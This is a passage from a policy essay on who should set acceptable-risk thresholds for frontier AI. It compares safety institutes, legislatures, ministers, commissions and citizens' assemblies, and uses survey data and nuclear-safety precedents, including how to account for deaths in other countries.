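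Another objection is that few people are qualified to work at an institute, and they may not think about risk as others do. Some evidence suggests that attitudes to AI depend on a general willingness to take risks. Respondents in *Support for AI Development* (2024) rated that willingness from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). Each extra point was associated with a rise of about 0.2 in agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". On that estimate, people at opposite ends of the risk scale would differ by about two points in their support.

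This doesn't show which way an institute's staff would lean. People who choose a career in AI may be unusually keen on it, while people who choose to study its dangers may be unusually worried. Either group could set a limit that most of the public would reject.

The wider pool of experts isn't very varied. Among the respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey who gave their details, about 65% were men, and 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France. Respondents mildly favoured basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63 on a scale from −2 to 2), perhaps because they are experts themselves, and were neutral about basing them on the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02).

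Legislators, like an institute's staff, aren't a cross-section of the public, but they belong to rival parties that have a reason to attack one another's assumptions. An institute would have to create such disagreement deliberately, for example by paying outside critics to find fault with its draft thresholds.

Participants at the workshop in Paris also warned that a number can make a political choice look like science. Dutch nuclear rules, which Koessler and colleagues cite, limit the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to 1 in 100,000 divided by N<sup>2</sup>. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, N is 100 and the limit is 1 in a billion. If the formula divided by N instead of N<sup>2</sup>, the limit would be 1 in 10 million, a hundred times looser. The exponent reflects how much worse the regulator considers one large disaster than many small ones, but a reader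 could easily mistake it for a finding about reactors.

Defenders of numerical thresholds usually reply that vague language hides the value judgements even more than a number does, and that a published number gives critics something definite to dispute. This is a good defence if whoever publishes the thresholds explains the value judgements behind them, but it leaves open who should make those judgements.

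The arguments for delegation seem strong enough to justify having an institute propose a risk threshold, explain its consequences and protect the resulting capability thresholds from short-term pressure. They don't justify letting it make the final decision on the risk threshold, because the arguments from commitment and expertise mostly support having experts apply a limit, and the objections about consent and fairness concern the choice of that limit.

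### Does an institute count as a regulator?

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". They say that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, particularly when a company's activities can harm outsiders. They cite a 2012 paper by Abrahamsen and Aven on why the authorities, and not the industry, need to define such limits. This argument gives at most limited support to a role for the institutes, because it compares regulators only with companies and not with legislatures or citizens' assemblies.

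Part of the argument for a regulator's legitimacy applies to an institute that isn't a regulator, since its staff don't profit from a model's release either. But a regulator's legitimacy also depends on a legal mandate, a duty to give reasons, and courts and legislators who can correct it. UK AISI and CAISI have no statutes of their own, so they would have to acquire these features before they could claim legitimacy on the same grounds.

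The argument fits the EU AI Office better because it is already a regulator, but regulating for some purposes doesn't authorise a body to make every value judgement in its field.

A better argument for the institutes starts from Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators should ideally define risk thresholds, but that companies should do so if regulators don't. An institute has a weaker claim to set a threshold than a regulator, but a stronger one than a company that profits from the release. If a company's threshold is an acceptable stopgap, an institute's published proposal should be at least as acceptable. The stopgap could become permanent, however, if ministers find it convenient to leave the decision alone. Having the threshold expire unless the legislature adopts it by a set date would help prevent this.

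The industry's position is less specific. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that risk thresholds involve difficult "normative tradeoffs", and recommends that they follow "a multilateral discussion involving stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle". Here "multilateral" seems to mean several kinds of participant, rather than the usual several governments. Elsewhere the document gives developers, deployers and regulators as examples of actors in the development lifecycle, but doesn't list the people who might die in an attack.

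A discussion of this kind would be useful because developers know what their safeguards cost, companies that build products on the models know how customers use them, and regulators know what they could enforce. But someone has to make the final decision, and the Frontier Model Forum doesn't say who should. Its members set most of the thresholds today, so they keep that power for as long as the discussion continues. The panels that Schuett and colleagues' respondents preferred are better because they include civil society and the people affected.

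### What the public accepts

The most direct evidence on how much AI risk the public would accept comes from a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, which Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. He summarises most of the questions without giving their exact wording.

| What the researchers asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| How safe AI should be compared with commercial aviation | 94% expect AI to be at least as safe |
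| A 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A 50-year delay | A majority would support it |
| A 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | Half would refuse |
| Whether government should put managing risks or driving innovation first | 72% chose managing risks |
| Whether they worry more about too little regulation or too much | 74% too little, 26% too much |
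| Whether they trust technology companies to ensure AI safety | 23% do |

These answers suggest that Australians are cautious, but they don't amount to a risk threshold. The support for a 10-year delay shows that most respondents prefer a 0.5% risk to a 5% one, but not that they would accept 0.5%. Half refused a 1% risk even in return for enormous benefits, so up to half may have been willing to take it, although a 1% chance of catastrophe is far more dangerous than flying. People evidently answer differently when they are told about the benefits.

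The comparison with aviation is also hard to apply. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year worldwide. For AI, someone would have to decide what corresponds to a flight. If it were a conversation with a chatbot, and people had a billion conversations a day, the standard would allow 33 deaths a day, or about 12,000 a year. If the standard were aviation's yearly total, it would allow about 150 a year. A respondent could reasonably have meant either of these, or simply "very safe". An institute that based a threshold on "what the public wants" would be making this choice itself, and the choice changes the number of deaths allowed by a factor of 80.

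The public's caution contrasts with what experts expect. Noetel cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, and he calculates that AI is at least 4,000 times more dangerous than flying. Multiplying his figure of 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, an average that must come mostly from a small chance of an immense disaster. In a more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (May and June 2026), experts and highly accurate forecasters thought that a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050.

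Experts consulted for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 types of risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. Their definition of catastrophe is broad, covering $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms as well as a million deaths. These forecasts are uncertain, but if they are even roughly right, a threshold that matched the Australian answers could halt much of the industry. A government should have to defend a decision with such large consequences in public, whichever way it goes.

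Noetel concludes from the survey that Australia needs mandatory testing and independent audits. Surveys of this kind are sensitive to wording, and respondents had no chance to question experts or hear the case for accepting more risk. The results are better evidence of the direction of public opinion than of any particular limit on risk that the public would support.

Americans have also become more worried about AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites Pew Research Center polls in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by June 2026. By then, only 9% were more excited than concerned. In an NBC News exit poll that November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI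 with data centres, so someone angry about a data centre near their home would count the same as someone afraid of biological weapons.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed AI experts and American voters in October 2023, asking "who should manage risks from advanced AI?" Respondents could choose technology companies, national governments, or "international treaties, organizations and NGOs", and both groups preferred the international option. This suggests that many voters don't see AI risk as a matter for one country. The choices didn't distinguish between a legislature, a minister and a technical institute, so the answers can't show which part of a government people would trust to set a risk threshold.

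### Who else could decide

A legislature has the best claim to set an acceptable level of risk if legitimacy depends on participation. Its main weakness is that it may avoid the difficult part of the decision, as Congress would if it passed the FRONTIER Act's limit on severity without a limit on probability.

A legislature's procedures can be poor too. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators, with technology executives among the guests. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected to the plan beforehand, complain that the Senate released no comprehensive public record of them. The resulting report emphasised funding for AI and contained little on safeguards. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed to the failure of several bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. Schumer blamed Senate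 Republicans for the failure, and both explanations may be partly true. Either way, a vote that followed private meetings with developers would do little to reassure people who suspect that the industry chose the acceptable level of risk.

A minister who acts on published advice can decide faster. British climate law works roughly this way. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends a limit on emissions for each five-year period. Ministers then propose a limit to Parliament and must publish their reasons if it differs from the committee's. For AI, UK AISI could supply the analysis and the minister could set the risk threshold with Parliament's approval. This keeps an elected person responsible. But the minister would still face the temptation Majone described, so Parliament would need to vote on relaxing the threshold later.

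An independent commission could have a broader membership than an institute, with doctors, lawyers, security experts and representatives of the people at risk as well as AI specialists. It could hold public hearings, and long terms would help its members resist short-term pressure. But as with an institute, voters couldn't remove its members. If a single minister appointed them, the commission could make that minister's preferred limit seem more neutral than it was.

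A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen at random to resemble the population, who hear evidence and debate a question before making recommendations. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. Parliament then called a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in 2018. The assembly showed that ordinary people can deliberate about a hard moral question at least as divisive as AI risk, although its members did not have to compare a probability of 1 in 10,000 with one of 1 in 10 billion.

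For AI, the members of an assembly could work from the same conditional recommendations as a minister, with an estimate of the benefits that each limit would delay. They wouldn't need to see classified details of weapons, because they could decide how much harm to accept without knowing how to cause it. The organisers could influence the result by choosing the options and witnesses, so developers, their critics and people outside the industry should all help to prepare the evidence. An assembly would make up for an institute's narrow membership better than a panel of experts could. But like an institute, it couldn't bind anyone unless a legislature adopted its recommendation.

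| Who decides | Participation | Prospects for good results | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | Weak, since nobody elects the staff | Strong on evidence, narrow on values | Can publish its reasons, but may keep some evidence secret |
| Legislature | Strong | Weak on detail and slow to revise | Strong if it debates and votes in public |
| Minister on published advice | Moderate, through the legislature | Good evidence, but short-term temptations | Strong if the minister must explain departures from the advice |
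| Independent commission | Weak, unless elected politicians approve its members | Broader expertise and a longer view | Strong if it holds public hearings |
| Citizens' assembly | Moderate, since the members resemble the public but don't answer to it | Uncertain for very small probabilities | Strong if the organisers choose witnesses fairly |

No single body in the table is strong in every column, which is a reason to combine them. The best combination is probably an assembly or commission that recommends a risk threshold and a legislature that votes on it, with the institute providing the analysis. This would be slow and expensive, but a risk threshold shouldn't need to change often. A country that needs a threshold sooner could let a minister set a temporary one based on the institute's published advice.

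### When the victims live in other countries

All of these arrangements give a say to only the people of one country. Frontier developers sell their services worldwide, so Koessler and colleagues think an AI threshold may have to cover harm anywhere. An American institute that set one would be deciding for billions of people who can't vote in American elections and may have no right to comment on its drafts.

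The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If an attack using an American model were equally likely to kill anyone on earth, about 96% of the expected deaths would be abroad, while American developers would collect most of the revenue. People in other countries would get some of the model's benefits, but they would have had no say in whether those benefits were worth the danger.

Whether a threshold counts foreign deaths also matters a great deal. Suppose Congress set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on attacks that kill 1,000 people in the United States. If each attack hit a single country, and the chance of a country being hit were proportional to its population, this limit would allow a worldwide risk of about 1 in 400 a year. An institute could therefore meet its legal duty while permitting a level of risk that no country would choose for itself.

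Countries may also want different limits, as the gap between the British and Czech accident limits suggests. But if the Czech Republic wanted a similarly strict limit on AI risk, it couldn't meet that limit by banning a model at home, because an attacker could use the model in another country and release a pathogen in Prague.

A treaty could set a common limit, and the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonised (1.14). Fort's small group of like-minded countries would be easier to organise than a worldwide treaty, but it would have the same problem with everyone outside the group. The American government's rejection of global AI governance makes either hard to achieve for the models that matter most.

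Countries can agree on evidence more easily than on an acceptable level of risk. The International AI Safety Report, written by independent experts, summarises the science for governments but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the *Second key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Several countries could similarly share a risk model but disagree about how much risk to accept.

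Even without a treaty, a country that hosts frontier developers could treat foreigners more fairly. Its legislature could instruct the institute to count deaths abroad the same as deaths at home, publish an estimate of the worldwide risk, and invite other governments to comment before a threshold takes effect. The host country would still make the final decision, but other governments would know how much risk it was accepting on their citizens' behalf and could use trade or diplomacy to press for a stricter limit.
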